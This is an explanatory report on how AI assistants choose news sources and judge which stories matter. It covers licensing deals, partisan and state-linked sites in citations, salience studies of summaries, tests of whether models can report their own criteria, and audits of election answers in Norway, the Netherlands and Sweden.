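An assistant that is blocked from an outlet's pages can often read about the same events elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, which took all its questions from BBC articles. They warn that chatbots with better access to the BBC had an advantage, and Gemini may have had more access in their test than in IPPR's. If its access was no better, it must have found most of the details in other outlets. A block would then mainly deprive it of the stories that only the BBC had and the BBC's judgment of which stories should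 lead.

Paywalls can have a similar effect. A study by the German think tank Agora collected 4,811 citations from five AI products, using 675 prompts that asked for the latest developments in domestic politics, foreign affairs, business, climate and migration. Fink & Fuchs' *How AI Chooses Its News Sources*, a summary by a public relations agency, reports that four of the five products cited a public broadcaster most. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity both favoured Tagesschau, Claude favoured ZDFheute, and Gemini favoured Deutschlandfunk. Fink & Fuchs point to these outlets' reputation, and to the fact that anybody can read them without paying. But a paywall does not keep every assistant away, since Grok's favourite outlet for the Senate races was *The New York Times*, which sells subscriptions. (A citation does not show that Grok read the whole article.)

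### Whether a deal buys citations

ChatGPT was the exception in the Agora study, citing Welt.de, the website of a conservative German daily, more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined. Welt.de received 382 citations across all five products, the most of any outlet in the study. ChatGPT gave 777 citations in total.

*Welt* belongs to Axel Springer, which has a contract with ChatGPT's owner, OpenAI. Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023) reported the agreement in December 2023 and described it as both a way to make ChatGPT's answers more accurate with vetted journalism and a source of training data. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *OpenAI partners with major news publisher Axel Springer*, says that ChatGPT would summarize relevant stories from *Welt*, *Bild*, *Politico* and *Business Insider*, including subscriber-only material,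 and link to the full articles. According to Fink & Fuchs, the Agora researchers suggest that the partnership may be one reason for *Welt*'s lead.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI ranks its partners' pages higher on purpose. The deal may also work through access alone. If ChatGPT can read all of a *Welt* article but only the opening of a competitor's, the *Welt* article will usually be more useful to it, even if nobody at OpenAI intends to favour *Welt*. Or the deal may make no difference, because OpenAI signs contracts with large publishers, which any search for German news would turn up anyway.

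Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, in *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, looked for signs that ChatGPT favours publishers with licensing deals. The researchers, from the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, analysed more than 24,000 answers to news questions over five weeks. They compared ChatGPT's website with its API, the connection through which programmers use OpenAI's models in their own software. The Decoder reports these results:

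| | ChatGPT website | API |
|---|---|---|
| Share of references to welt.de and bild.de | about 13% | 2% |
| Rank of welt.de among sources | 1st | 61st |
| Rank of bild.de among sources | 5th | 158th |
| Share of sources from public broadcasters | 34.6% | 12.2% |

*Welt* ranked 61st through the API, which is strong evidence that the deal makes a difference. If *Welt* came first simply because it is prominent on the web, it should also have done well through the API. The Agora study is also strong evidence of this, since *Welt* was not the top outlet for any of the other four products.

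But the website and the API also differ in other ways. The API relied much more on Wikipedia, which supplied almost 15% of its citations, and on small specialist sites, while the website favoured well-known news outlets. Public broadcasters are not part of the Springer deal, yet their share was 2.8 times as high on the website. The two Springer sites had a share of 2% on the API and about 13% on the website. A 2.8-fold difference would have put them at only about 6% on the website, so a general preference for well-known outlets accounts for less than half of their share there. The deal could account for much of the rest, but so might other differences between the two systems. Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues themselves report a stronger presence of licensed outlets on the website, but found no clear or consistent pattern in the use of traditional news outlets overall.

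Evidence from outside Germany also suggests that licensing deals only partly explain which outlets assistants use. In IPPR's test, ChatGPT used *The Guardian*, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers, *The Telegraph* in 4%, *The Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. But Google's assistant, Gemini, used *The Guardian* in 53% of its answers, which an agreement with OpenAI can hardly explain.

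A deal does not guarantee citations either. Klonick and DiResta report that the discussion site Reddit has data licensing agreements with OpenAI and Google, each reportedly worth $60 million to $70 million. The analytics company Promptwatch found that Reddit supplied an average of 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations from July 18 to August 7, 2026. On August 8, ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into several searches, and Reddit's share began to fall. From August 14 to 17 it averaged 0.52%, a drop of 86%. Reddit's share had also fallen from about 10% to about 2% in September 2025, around the time of Google's cut in search results, but the analytics company Semrush doubted that the cut could explain so large a fall. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the reason in either case. Reddit's agreements may have more to do with training models than with search, so they are a weaker test than Springer's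 of whether deals lead to citations.

The Springer deal most likely helps to explain *Welt*'s position in ChatGPT, probably at least in part by giving ChatGPT access to the articles. A better test would track an outlet's citations before and after it signs with one AI company, alongside its citations over the same months in assistants from companies it has not signed with. That would separate the effect of a deal from the effect of being well known. It would not show whether the company had ranked its partner higher or had merely gained access to the articles, which outsiders could learn only from the company.

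The reason makes little difference to somebody who asks ChatGPT in German what matters today, because the stories that *Welt*'s editors chose are more likely to be candidates for the answer in either case. This does not necessarily tilt the answers to the right overall. The Decoder reports that the outlets ChatGPT cited were, on average, close to the political centre of the German population. But a mix of one conservative paper and several left-leaning outlets could produce the same average as a list of centrist ones.

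AI assistants do not always rely heavily on one outlet. In a study by fög (2025), a media research centre at the University of Zurich, journalism made up 73.2% of the sources that ChatGPT cited and 66.5% of Perplexity's. On questions about Switzerland, Swiss news media made up 36.7% of ChatGPT's citations and 47.1% of Perplexity's, and no single type of Swiss outlet clearly dominated.

### Sites made for assistants to find

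Some groups want assistants to read their websites. American researchers use the term "pink slime" for sites that look like independent local newspapers but promote a political side. Analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how often chatbots cite pink slime sites and published the results in *Politico Magazine* in September 2026. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the article at length. NewsGuard picked six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and wrote questions about candidates and issues those sites had recently covered. It put the questions to seven chatbots and got 24 answers from each, 168 in total.

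The chatbots cited at least one of the partisan sites in 48.2% of the answers. ChatGPT did so most often, at 70.8%, and Grok least often, at 29.2%. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so small gaps mean little. Copilot's 54.2% and Claude's 50%, for example, differ by one answer. In 7.7% of all answers, a partisan site was the only source cited in the text, although the list at the end included other sources. Only one of the 168 answers mentioned that a site was partisan.

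NewsGuard built its questions from these sites' coverage, so the 48.2% measures how often chatbots cite partisan sites when one has already written about the subject, not how often they do so in all answers about the election. For a minor local race, such coverage may be most of what a search can find. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

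In the audit, the chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The left-leaning sites published far more, and NewsGuard suspects that this explains the gap more than any bias in the chatbots does. If NewsGuard is right, a group could make its favourite issue more likely to appear in an assistant's answer by publishing many articles about it.

One person may be able to influence the answers of several assistants. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes a *Washington Post* test of answers about the 2026 elections. ChatGPT cited an obscure website called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Ben Torres Ezrick controls the site and built it with AI. Claude at first used established nonprofit voter guides, but it also frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in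 the newspaper's second round of tests.

Asking for more variety can bring in worse sources. The Decoder reports that when Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a broad mix of outlets, its website listed 1.9 times as many sources and its API 1.4 times as many. The additions included news-pravda.com, which has reported ties to the Russian government, and some addresses that do not exist. In the Agora study, the prompts asked only for the latest developments and links to sources, but Claude still repeatedly cited the Pravda network, which includes that site, without distinguishing it from ordinary news organizations.

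Companies can probably screen out some of this material. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) investigated another set of lookalike sites, of unknown origin, that targeted important US House races. ChatGPT used these sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

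## How the model picks out what is important, and how well it can say why

An assistant usually reads far more material than its answer can hold. Ten articles might run to 8,000 words, while an answer to "What is the most important news today?" might run to 200. Before language models, summarizing programs typically scored each sentence, for example by counting how many of the document's most frequent words it contained, and kept the highest-scoring ones, so anyone could look up why a sentence had been kept. A language model doesn't have to score the stories. It writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and each step depends on the question, the company's instructions, the retrieved pages and the text so far. Many current models write out some reasoning first, which may compare stories, but they produce that reasoning in the same way.

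### Where a sense of importance could come from

Heavily covered events take up more of a model's training text, so a model could absorb editors' news values along with their articles. For general-purpose assistants, this is conjecture. The nearest evidence comes from Welsh and colleagues, who trained models on news homepages and found that each outlet's priorities carried over to a list of city policies. But those models learned from pairs of stories with the more prominent one marked, and ordinary training text seldom shows how prominent a story was.

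Companies then train models further on example answers and on people's ratings of answers. If the raters liked news summaries that opened with politics, the model would presumably learn to open with politics. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the ratings, but experiments show that further training can give a model an arbitrary set of priorities. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models on choices between options described by several attributes. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), which assesses the evidence that models can observe their own workings, the researchers gave each imaginary person five random weights for how much each attribute mattered. They then trained the models on 5,000 of that person's choices without stating the weights. The weights implied by the models' later choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, where 1 is a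 perfect match and 0 is no relation.

The effect of the prompt is better established. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences a model picked from web pages with the sentences readers had highlighted. On the same pages, the model agreed with readers about twice as well when it was asked to rank sentences by importance as when it was asked which ones a typical reader would highlight. A company's standing instructions to its assistant, which users rarely see, could presumably shift a selection of news by as much.

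The order of the retrieved pages also matters. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write neutral overviews of 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against. Each set was presented in all six possible orders. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the overviews were closest to whichever article came first. Position explained only 4% to 7% of the variation, however, and its effect was not statistically significant on measures of shared wording and factual consistency. Still, a search engine's ranking could affect an answer in two ways, by determining which pages the model gets and which one it reads first.

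Repetition also affects models' answers, at least for yes-or-no questions. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that all contradicted the answer the model would otherwise have given. Different documents changed 63% to 68% of the answers, depending on the model, and paraphrases of a single document changed 70% to 77%. When an answer changed, it took slightly more paraphrases than different documents. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repetition can also override a model's preference for credible sources, and that telling the model to consider credibility weakens the effect without removing it.

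News searches often return many near-copies of the same agency report, because outlets republish it with small changes. An event covered this way might appear in the assistant's answer even if only one reporter had looked into it. This is an inference from tests of what models conclude, which did not examine how models select stories.

### What survives when a summary shrinks

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2025) infers what models treat as important from what they leave out. It assumes that a model with less room drops the least important information first.

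The researchers had 13 models, including several versions of Llama and GPT-4o, summarize each document in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, five times at each length. GPT-4o then read a sample of the summaries and wrote questions that most documents of that kind would answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" Software grouped questions with the same meaning, and the researchers merged the remaining duplicates by hand, which left 10 to 21 questions for each kind of document. A smaller model answered each question from the full document and split its answer into single claims. Another program then checked which of those claims each summary supported.

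The *answerability* of a question from a summary is the share of the full answer's claims that the summary supports. If the full answer contains *n* claims, it is

$$\text{answerability} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}{n}$$

where *e*₁ is 1 if the summary supports the first claim and 0 if it does not, and likewise for the other claims. Suppose the full answer to a question about a vaccine trial's results contains eight claims. A 200-word summary that supports six of them scores 0.75, and a 20-word summary that supports two scores 0.25. The researchers averaged the scores over all documents that answer the question. A question that 10-word summaries still answer well counts as more important to the model than one that only the 200-word summaries answer.

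The documents were 200 clinical trial abstracts, 185 literature reviews from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts. None were news. The researchers chose unusual tasks so that models would have seen few ready-made summaries of such texts in training. The newest models date from 2024.

As summaries got shorter, the models dropped information in a fairly consistent order. Even 10-word summaries of clinical trials tended to keep the subject of the study and the condition being treated, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Topics that were common in the documents were not always included, and some less common ones were. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts consistently mentioned them.

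Each model was also consistent across five attempts at the same summary. Agreement on which claims to include was about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other documents, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Different models made broadly compatible choices, and pairs of models from the same company did not reliably agree more than pairs from different companies.

### What models say is important

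The researchers then asked 18 experts, including physicians for the clinical trials, to rate how important each question was for a summary, from 1 to 5. They gave the models nearly the same instructions. The table shows rank correlations averaged over the kinds of document, with a baseline that used random summaries and random ratings. (GPT-4o did not summarize the meetings.)

| Comparison | Average of models | GPT-4o | Random baseline |
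|---|---|---|---|
| A model's summaries with its other summaries | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| A model's ratings with its other ratings | 0.45 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| A model's ratings with its own summaries | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| A model's ratings with experts' ratings | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| A model's summaries with experts' ratings | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The models' ratings matched their own behaviour only weakly to moderately. GPT-4o-mini's matched best, at 0.56. In one example from the clinical trials, a model rated the question about statistically significant results 4 out of 5 and called such results essential, but its summaries implied a rating of about 2.5. All three physicians rated the question 5.

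Part of this gap is noise, because ratings that change from one attempt to the next can't correlate strongly with anything. But GPT-4o's ratings were fairly stable, and they still correlated slightly better with the experts' ratings (0.53) than with its own summaries (0.50). A model's stated criterion may therefore reflect what people generally call important about as much as it reflects what the model does.

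The weak agreement between summaries and experts is harder to interpret. It averaged 0.24, barely above the level for random summaries. For clinical trials it was 0.25, compared with 0.31 for random summaries and 0.46 among the physicians themselves. Models that write usable summaries probably choose content better than chance, so the answerability score is probably a crude measure. It favours questions with short answers, because a summary may state a trial's main result clearly and still support only one of the twelve claims in a detailed answer.

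Trienes and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' ratings are not a firm standard either, because people may not write summaries the way they say they would. In astrophysics, the experts agreed with each other at only 0.16, so the models had little consensus to match. On meetings, where experts agreed at 0.60, several models reached 0.51 to 0.59.

### Other tests of whether models can report their criteria

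The models trained on random preferences described themselves somewhat better. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 between the weights these models said they gave each attribute and the weights behind their choices. The models could not have guessed these weights from common sense, since the same models without the extra training gave answers that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01. They also could not have inferred the weights from their own earlier choices, which they did not see.

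According to the paper, though, this may not be introspection, because training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences that the model looks up without observing any decision. The experiment also measured lasting preferences, not how a model reached a particular answer. If a user asks an assistant "Why these stories?", it might correctly say that it generally favours politics and still be wrong about why it led with an earthquake today.

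*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a similar design and separates two things. The first is whether the model's choices follow the weights it was supposed to learn. The second, *faithfulness*, is the correlation between the weights the model reports and the weights its choices imply. An assistant with priorities nobody intended could still be faithful if it described them accurately. Researchers could measure faithfulness for news by showing an assistant thousands of pairs of stories, estimating its weights from its choices, and comparing them with the weights it reports when asked separately.

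Naphade tested how well Llama-3.1-70B could explain single answers. The test used 200 questions with about nine documents each. It asked the model which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. But the test was hard, because removing a document barely changed this model's answers on average, so the most influential document may have had only slightly more effect than the next.

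### Newer models and news articles

*What Matters to an LLM?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did use news. Seven models, of which DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most capable, each wrote ten summaries of every article in a set of 3,000 from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The summaries ranged from 10 to 100 words. A word's importance was the share of the ten summaries that contained it. The models' importance scores were again broadly similar to each other and sharply different from those of older summarizing methods. Unlike in the 2025 study, models from the same family were the most similar, and this pattern was clearer for news than for chat conversations.

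Names and central events scored highest. Any short summary has to say who did what, so this doesn't necessarily show a preference for famous people, one of the oldest items on lists of news values. The experiment measured importance only within an article, so a model could pick out the key facts of an earthquake report very well and still rank the earthquake below a budget story.

The researchers also trained small programs to predict each word's importance from a model's internal activity as it processed the article. Predictions were best from the middle and later layers, and much better than those from copies of the models with scrambled weights. This method can be used to study a model's priorities without relying on its own explanation of them, but it requires access to the model's internals. The results show correlation, not causation, and another of the paper's internal measures tracked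 importance poorly in news articles.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested more recent models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, and found much better agreement with people. They used 120 web pages on which at least twelve readers had highlighted passages. Each model kept the fifth of the sentences it ranked most important. GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the most-highlighted sentences, compared with 19.9% of other sentences of similar length at a similar place on the page. This gap of about 18 percentage points was the same as a single human reader's on the pages where the two could be compared. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 23 points on those pages, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. A word-counting method from 1958 had a gap of about 9 points.

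This seems to contradict the weak agreement that Trienes and colleagues found. Newer models may be better, but the task also changed. Readers marked actual sentences on pages they had chosen to read, while the 2025 experts rated abstract questions. Nakayashiki and Watanabe, who work at Glasp, which makes a highlighting tool, say the conflict is unresolved. Their readers all used one platform, and highlights show what readers wanted to keep, which may not be what was important. Nakayashiki and Watanabe also did not ask the models to explain their rankings, so the improvement does not show that newer models can describe their criteria better.

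### Coverage as a stand-in for importance

Vasilyev and Bohannon (2024), in *How to Discern Important Urgent News?*, looked for a substitute for a model's judgment that takes less computation. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo score up to 20,000 texts from each of four news collections on a scale of 1 (not news) to 5 (highly important and urgent). The prompt did not define importance. In the examples they print, the model gave a 4 to both evidence for the Higgs boson and a court's release of George Zimmerman on bail.

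They then used software to sort the articles into clusters by subject, and gave each cluster the average score of its articles. For each cluster they measured the distance in meaning to every other cluster, and calculated

$$D = D_{90} - D_{50}$$

where *D*₅₀ is the median distance and *D*₉₀ is the distance that 90% of the other clusters fall within. *D* is large when at least half of the other clusters are close compared with the most distant ones. It correlated with the model's scores at about 0.35 on average, using Kendall's tau, the measure of shared ordering that Welsh and colleagues used for outlets. The median distance alone managed only 0.19.

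Vasilyev and Bohannon suggest that important news turns up in coverage of many subjects. A war, for instance, might appear in articles about oil prices, refugees and football, which would draw the clusters of articles on those subjects closer to it. If they are right, the range of subjects a story touches is a partial proxy for the importance a model assigns it. This range differs from the volume of coverage, since a celebrity trial could fill hundreds of articles without touching any other subject. Vasilyev and Bohannon did not report whether clusters with more articles got higher scores.

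The model also scored each article on its own, based on its opening lines, so it could not have counted how many other articles covered the same event. It must have responded to the text itself or to something it had learned in training. It may have learned from past coverage that certain kinds of event get reported everywhere, but the experiment cannot show this. The scores may also reflect urgency more than importance, in which case a slow famine could score poorly. When the researchers had smaller models sort articles, the labels "urgent" and "not urgent" matched GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores much better than "important" and "not important" did.

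### Models with written criteria

Someone can also write the criteria into the prompt. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* did this for a reporter covering the use of generative AI in newsrooms. The prompt asked for a score from 1 to 5 based on timeliness, impact, potential for controversy, and appeal to a general audience, with general appeal counting double. Three of the researchers scored 75 examples of newsroom AI by hand, and five OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-5, scored the same examples.

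The models exactly matched the average human score 14% to 46% of the time and came within one point 72% to 92% of the time, though coming within one point is easy on a five-point scale. All five models had larger squared errors than a rule that gave every example the same score, the human average across all examples. The three human judges hardly agreed with each other either, even though all were researchers on the same project. Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.03 to 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

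In a one-week trial, o3 found 274 possible leads in 89 articles, and the reporter checked a random sample of 20. The model's score was within a point of the reporter's for only 47% of the sample. Of the leads the model rated 4 or higher, half also got at least a 4 from the reporter. Three of those were new to the reporter, which is useful for a system that cost about 15 cents per run. But the model overrated vague ideas such as "AI-driven investigative tools", and when it scored a lead too low, it tended to undervalue real-world impact, one of the four written criteria, relative to technical novelty.

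Nobody could have noticed that from the scores alone, because the model gave one overall score for newsworthiness rather than a score for each of the four criteria. A reader cannot tell whether it gave general appeal double weight or ignored it. The prompt also told the model to consider whether the item was important, which left the model to decide partly for itself what counts as important.

The Public Service Algorithm splits the judgment up further, scoring each article on in-depth analysis, diversity, cross-border relevance and a forward-looking approach. Mel and Noir developed it at the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, to help editors choose articles for a shared European news service (*Public Service Algorithm*, 2025). Each criterion has a list of five items, and the model gives the article one point for each item it meets. For in-depth analysis, the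 items are verifiable facts, essential details, an expert voice, at least two named sources, and broader insights. The model writes out its reasons before it gives the score.

Mel and Noir tested eight models on 30 articles that 27 editors also rated. Individual editors' ratings often differed by about two points, but their averages were fairly reliable, most of all for in-depth analysis and least for the forward-looking approach. The two best models, Qwen 72B and Mistral Nemo, each picked four of the editors' top five articles. The figure in the paper's text is 75%, but its lists show four out of five. Three other models picked three, and the remaining three picked two. Random picks would match fewer than one on average.

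The models and editors agreed less on diversity, which the models tended to score lower, and on the forward-looking approach. The same article appeared in the top five of six of the eight models, but not in the editors' top five. The models may share a bias, or they may have followed their instructions more literally, since Mel and Noir gave them a longer guide than the editors got. The sample was small, many editors did not rate every article, and all the ratings were based on English versions, which may have lost local context that matters for diversity.

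Writing the criteria down does let people inspect the standard. The guide for diversity, for example, gives an article one point each for focusing on an ethnic or linguistic minority, a disadvantaged age group or disability, and a gender or sexual minority. The other two points are for personal testimony and for explaining the group's vulnerability. A report on a Roma community that included testimony and explained the group's vulnerability would therefore get three out of five, unless it also focused on the other kinds of group. A report on homeless people could get at most two. An editor who thinks these scores are wrong can point to the criteria that produce them.

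An editor can more easily check whether the model applied the standard when each item is specific. Checking whether an article names two sources takes a minute, but "provides broader insights" leaves nearly as much to the model's judgment as "important" does. The reasons the model writes may be no better a guide to its choice than the ratings in the 2025 study were. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give depth relative to diversity. Mel and Noir ranked the articles by average score, which apparently gives all four criteria equal weight.

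## Whose priorities the answers reflect

An assistant's answer to "What is the most important news today?" may resemble a newspaper's front page, the worries people report to pollsters, or a list of the events that harm the most people. Researchers can measure the resemblance by comparing the assistant's ranking with one from elsewhere, called a *reference agenda*. People disagree about which reference agenda the assistant should resemble, and the measurement doesn't settle that question.

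### Comparing two rankings

A standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation. The researcher ranks the same *n* stories twice, once in the assistant's order and once in the reference order, and takes the difference *d* between each story's two ranks. Then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0, on average, for unrelated ones. Like Kendall's tau, it measures how closely two orders agree, but it squares the differences in rank, so one story far out of place lowers the result more than several slightly out of place.

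Suppose one day's news consists of an interest rate rise, a minister's resignation, a foreign earthquake, a malaria vaccine trial and an ambulance strike. The table gives invented ranks for these stories from an assistant and three reference agendas.

| Story | Assistant | Front page | Opinion poll | Lives at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate rise | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Resignation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
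| Earthquake | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Vaccine trial | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ambulance strike | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The front page order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the assistant's is 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four stories differ by one place and one is in the same place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.3 for the poll and −0.9 for lives at stake. This assistant's order is close to the editors', loosely related to the public's, and nearly the reverse of the order by lives at stake.

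But one day's list is weak evidence. Five stories have 120 possible orders, and 8 of them correlate with the front page at 0.8 or more, so a random shuffle would reach 0.8 about one time in 15. The formula also requires a rank for every story in both lists. If the assistant leaves out the earthquake, the researcher can drop it from the comparison, which hides the most serious disagreement, or rank it below everything the assistant did list. And polls usually ask about problems, such as the cost of living, so someone has to decide which problem each event belongs to, and the vaccine trial might not belong to any.

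Even a reliable correlation of 0.8 with front pages would not show that the assistant judges news as editors do, because an assistant that searches for "top news today" reads those front pages and might be repeating their order.

### Changing only the country

A paired test can isolate a single criterion. A researcher writes two versions of a report on an earthquake that killed 400 people, one set in Italy and the other in Bangladesh, changing only the place names. With web search off, the researcher gives the assistant one version with nine other stories and asks it to rank all ten by importance. The researcher then repeats the request in a new conversation, using the other version and the same nine stories. If the earthquake usually ranks second when it strikes Italy and sixth when it strikes Bangladesh, the assistant's ranking depends on the country.

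Someone who thinks nearness matters would want the ranking to depend partly on the country where the earthquake happens, so the researcher should also vary where the user lives. If the Italian earthquake ranks higher for users in Rome and the Bangladeshi one higher for users in Dhaka, nearness is a good explanation. If the Italian one ranks higher for both, the assistant is probably reproducing the preference for elite nations that Galtung and Ruge described in 1965. The researcher could also raise the death toll in Bangladesh until the two versions rank equally. If that took 2,000 deaths, one death in Italy would count as much as five in Bangladesh.

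The paired test covers only the ranking step, not the search that comes before it in ordinary use.

Repeated runs are necessary because an assistant can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it puts the earthquake first in 60% of its answers, whichever country the earthquake strikes. If a researcher asked only once about each of two countries, the earthquake would come first in only one of the two answers 48% of the time, and the researcher could mistake chance for bias. With 100 answers for each country, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 percentage points. The researcher should also shuffle the stories between runs, because their order can affect the answer.

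Repeating an audit months later is also useful. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the chatbots were "sensitive to steering" and that the traits they associated with each candidate shifted over time. A bias found in March may therefore be gone by autumn, or a new one may have appeared.

### The Norwegian election of 2025

A study of Norway's 2025 parliamentary election comes closest to this kind of comparison with a real news agenda. Geiß, a media researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared how much emphasis chatbots, search engines and news websites gave to different issues, candidates and parties during the campaign.

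For conventional queries, all three placed very similar emphasis on issues and candidates. A voter who asked a chatbot an ordinary question about the election would have seen much the same issues as on a news site. One likely reason is that chatbots with web search draw on news sites. Another is that a campaign has a fairly small set of issues, which the parties promote, so any competent summary would mention most of them. An ordinary day's news is a harder test because an assistant may have to compare the importance of a foreign earthquake with that of a domestic budget.

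The main difference was that the news media focused on the large parties, while the chatbots gave roughly similar attention to all the major ones. The chatbots were not simply copying the editors' priorities. Their developers may have trained them to be even-handed, though comparing outputs cannot establish that. Both policies can be defended. Equal space is fair to the parties, but if one party has the support of 28% of voters and another has 4%, the small party gets seven times as much space per supporter. Allocating space in proportion to support is fair to the voters, but it makes it harder for a small party to grow into a large one.

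Chatbots do not treat parties evenly in every task. *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes a test of four chatbots before the Dutch election that October. The regulator asked them for voting advice and compared the results with two established online voting tools. The chatbots ranked either PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. The results from the two countries are compatible, because a chatbot could describe every party at similar length when asked about an election and still keep recommending the same two when asked how to vote.

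Geiß also tried less conventional queries that gave personal information, such as the user's occupation or ideology. The chatbots then shifted their focus significantly towards issues and parties specific to the query. A nurse and a farmer who mentioned their jobs might have read rather different accounts of the campaign. Geiß thinks users and chatbots could in this way create an entry point into "self-reinforcing spirals of partisan selectivity", in which people's political views affect what they read, which then strengthens those views.

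This had probably not happened on a large scale in 2025. In a small survey of voters that accompanied the study, few people used chatbots, and those who did mostly wrote conventional prompts. A broader NTNU study of the same campaign, which combined a survey with content from newspapers, television, social media and chatbot answers, also suggests this. forskning.no's *Tradisjonelle medier setter fortsatt dagsorden i valgkampen* (2026), an article that NTNU produced and paid for, quotes the media researcher Hedvig Tønnesen as concluding that most voters largely encountered a common agenda, although channels prioritized the campaign's issues somewhat differently. The two studies may share data, so the second may not independently confirm the first.

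Other election audits measure which side a model takes on an issue, not how much attention it gives the issue. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models before the Swedish election of September 2026. According to *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a Chalmers University of Technology press release on the study, the models wrote just over 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. The researchers classified the texts as positive, negative or neutral and compared them with the parties' positions. Most models landed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. But the researchers chose the 107 issues, so the results don't show which issues a model would raise itself. A model that was neutral on all of them could still open every answer about the election with migration.

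### Unstated values in everyday tasks

Some research outside politics examines which priorities models show when the instructions don't state any. Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave 30 tasks to six models and to 100 paid participants in the United States. Each model did each task 100 times, with its history cleared between attempts. The tasks included choosing a flight, splitting a class into study groups and calculating a restaurant bill with a tip. The instructions did not say how much weight to give a flight's lower emissions, for instance, so the choice revealed what the model or person valued.

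On 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people. The models differed significantly from each other on 27 tasks, and newer versions often differed from older ones in the same family. About three-quarters of the people chose to pay 11% more for a fruit basket from a farmers' market than for one from a chain store, while most models rarely did. GPT-3.5 regularly tipped less than 10%, while Gemini and the people averaged nearly 20%. When assigning pupils to study groups, people and GPT-4o often spread out the high achievers, while the other five models separated pupils by apparent ability.

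A few of the tasks resemble news selection. One was to choose the five most important points for introducing somebody, another was to prioritize emails, and a third was to summarize a news article about a virtual-reality headset, which the researchers chose to test attention to privacy. None involved ranking events. The study therefore supports the general idea that models fill gaps in instructions with their own priorities, which may differ from people's and change from one version to the next, but it does not show what those priorities are for news.

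The human answers are a debatable standard even for the everyday tasks. All the participants lived in one country, and people may choose the farmers' market more readily in a survey than when spending their own money. The main data date from 2024, when two of the six models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were already older versions. Statistically significant differences can also be small, though the ones above are not. In later checks on selected tasks, the researchers reworded the prompts, changed the order of the options, and specified the United States, Denmark or Japan as the setting. An audit of news rankings would need the same precautions.

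A larger study, *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025), compared the stated priorities of 75 models with those of 376 people. The researchers had first asked 11 models what an AI system needs to function well, and sorted the answers into six themes: performance, adaptive capacity, social good, ethics and responsibility, relational integration, and agency. Most of the 75 models ranked the themes in the same order as the people did, and both gave agency low priority. But some models systematically exaggerated the differences between themes. Larger, newer or more capable models were not consistently closer to people's priorities.

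The themes are about AI systems, so the results provide almost no evidence about whether a model would lead with an earthquake or a budget. Lau and colleagues also caution that the rankings are rhetoric and may not match what a model does. Trienes and colleagues' tests of summaries support this caution.

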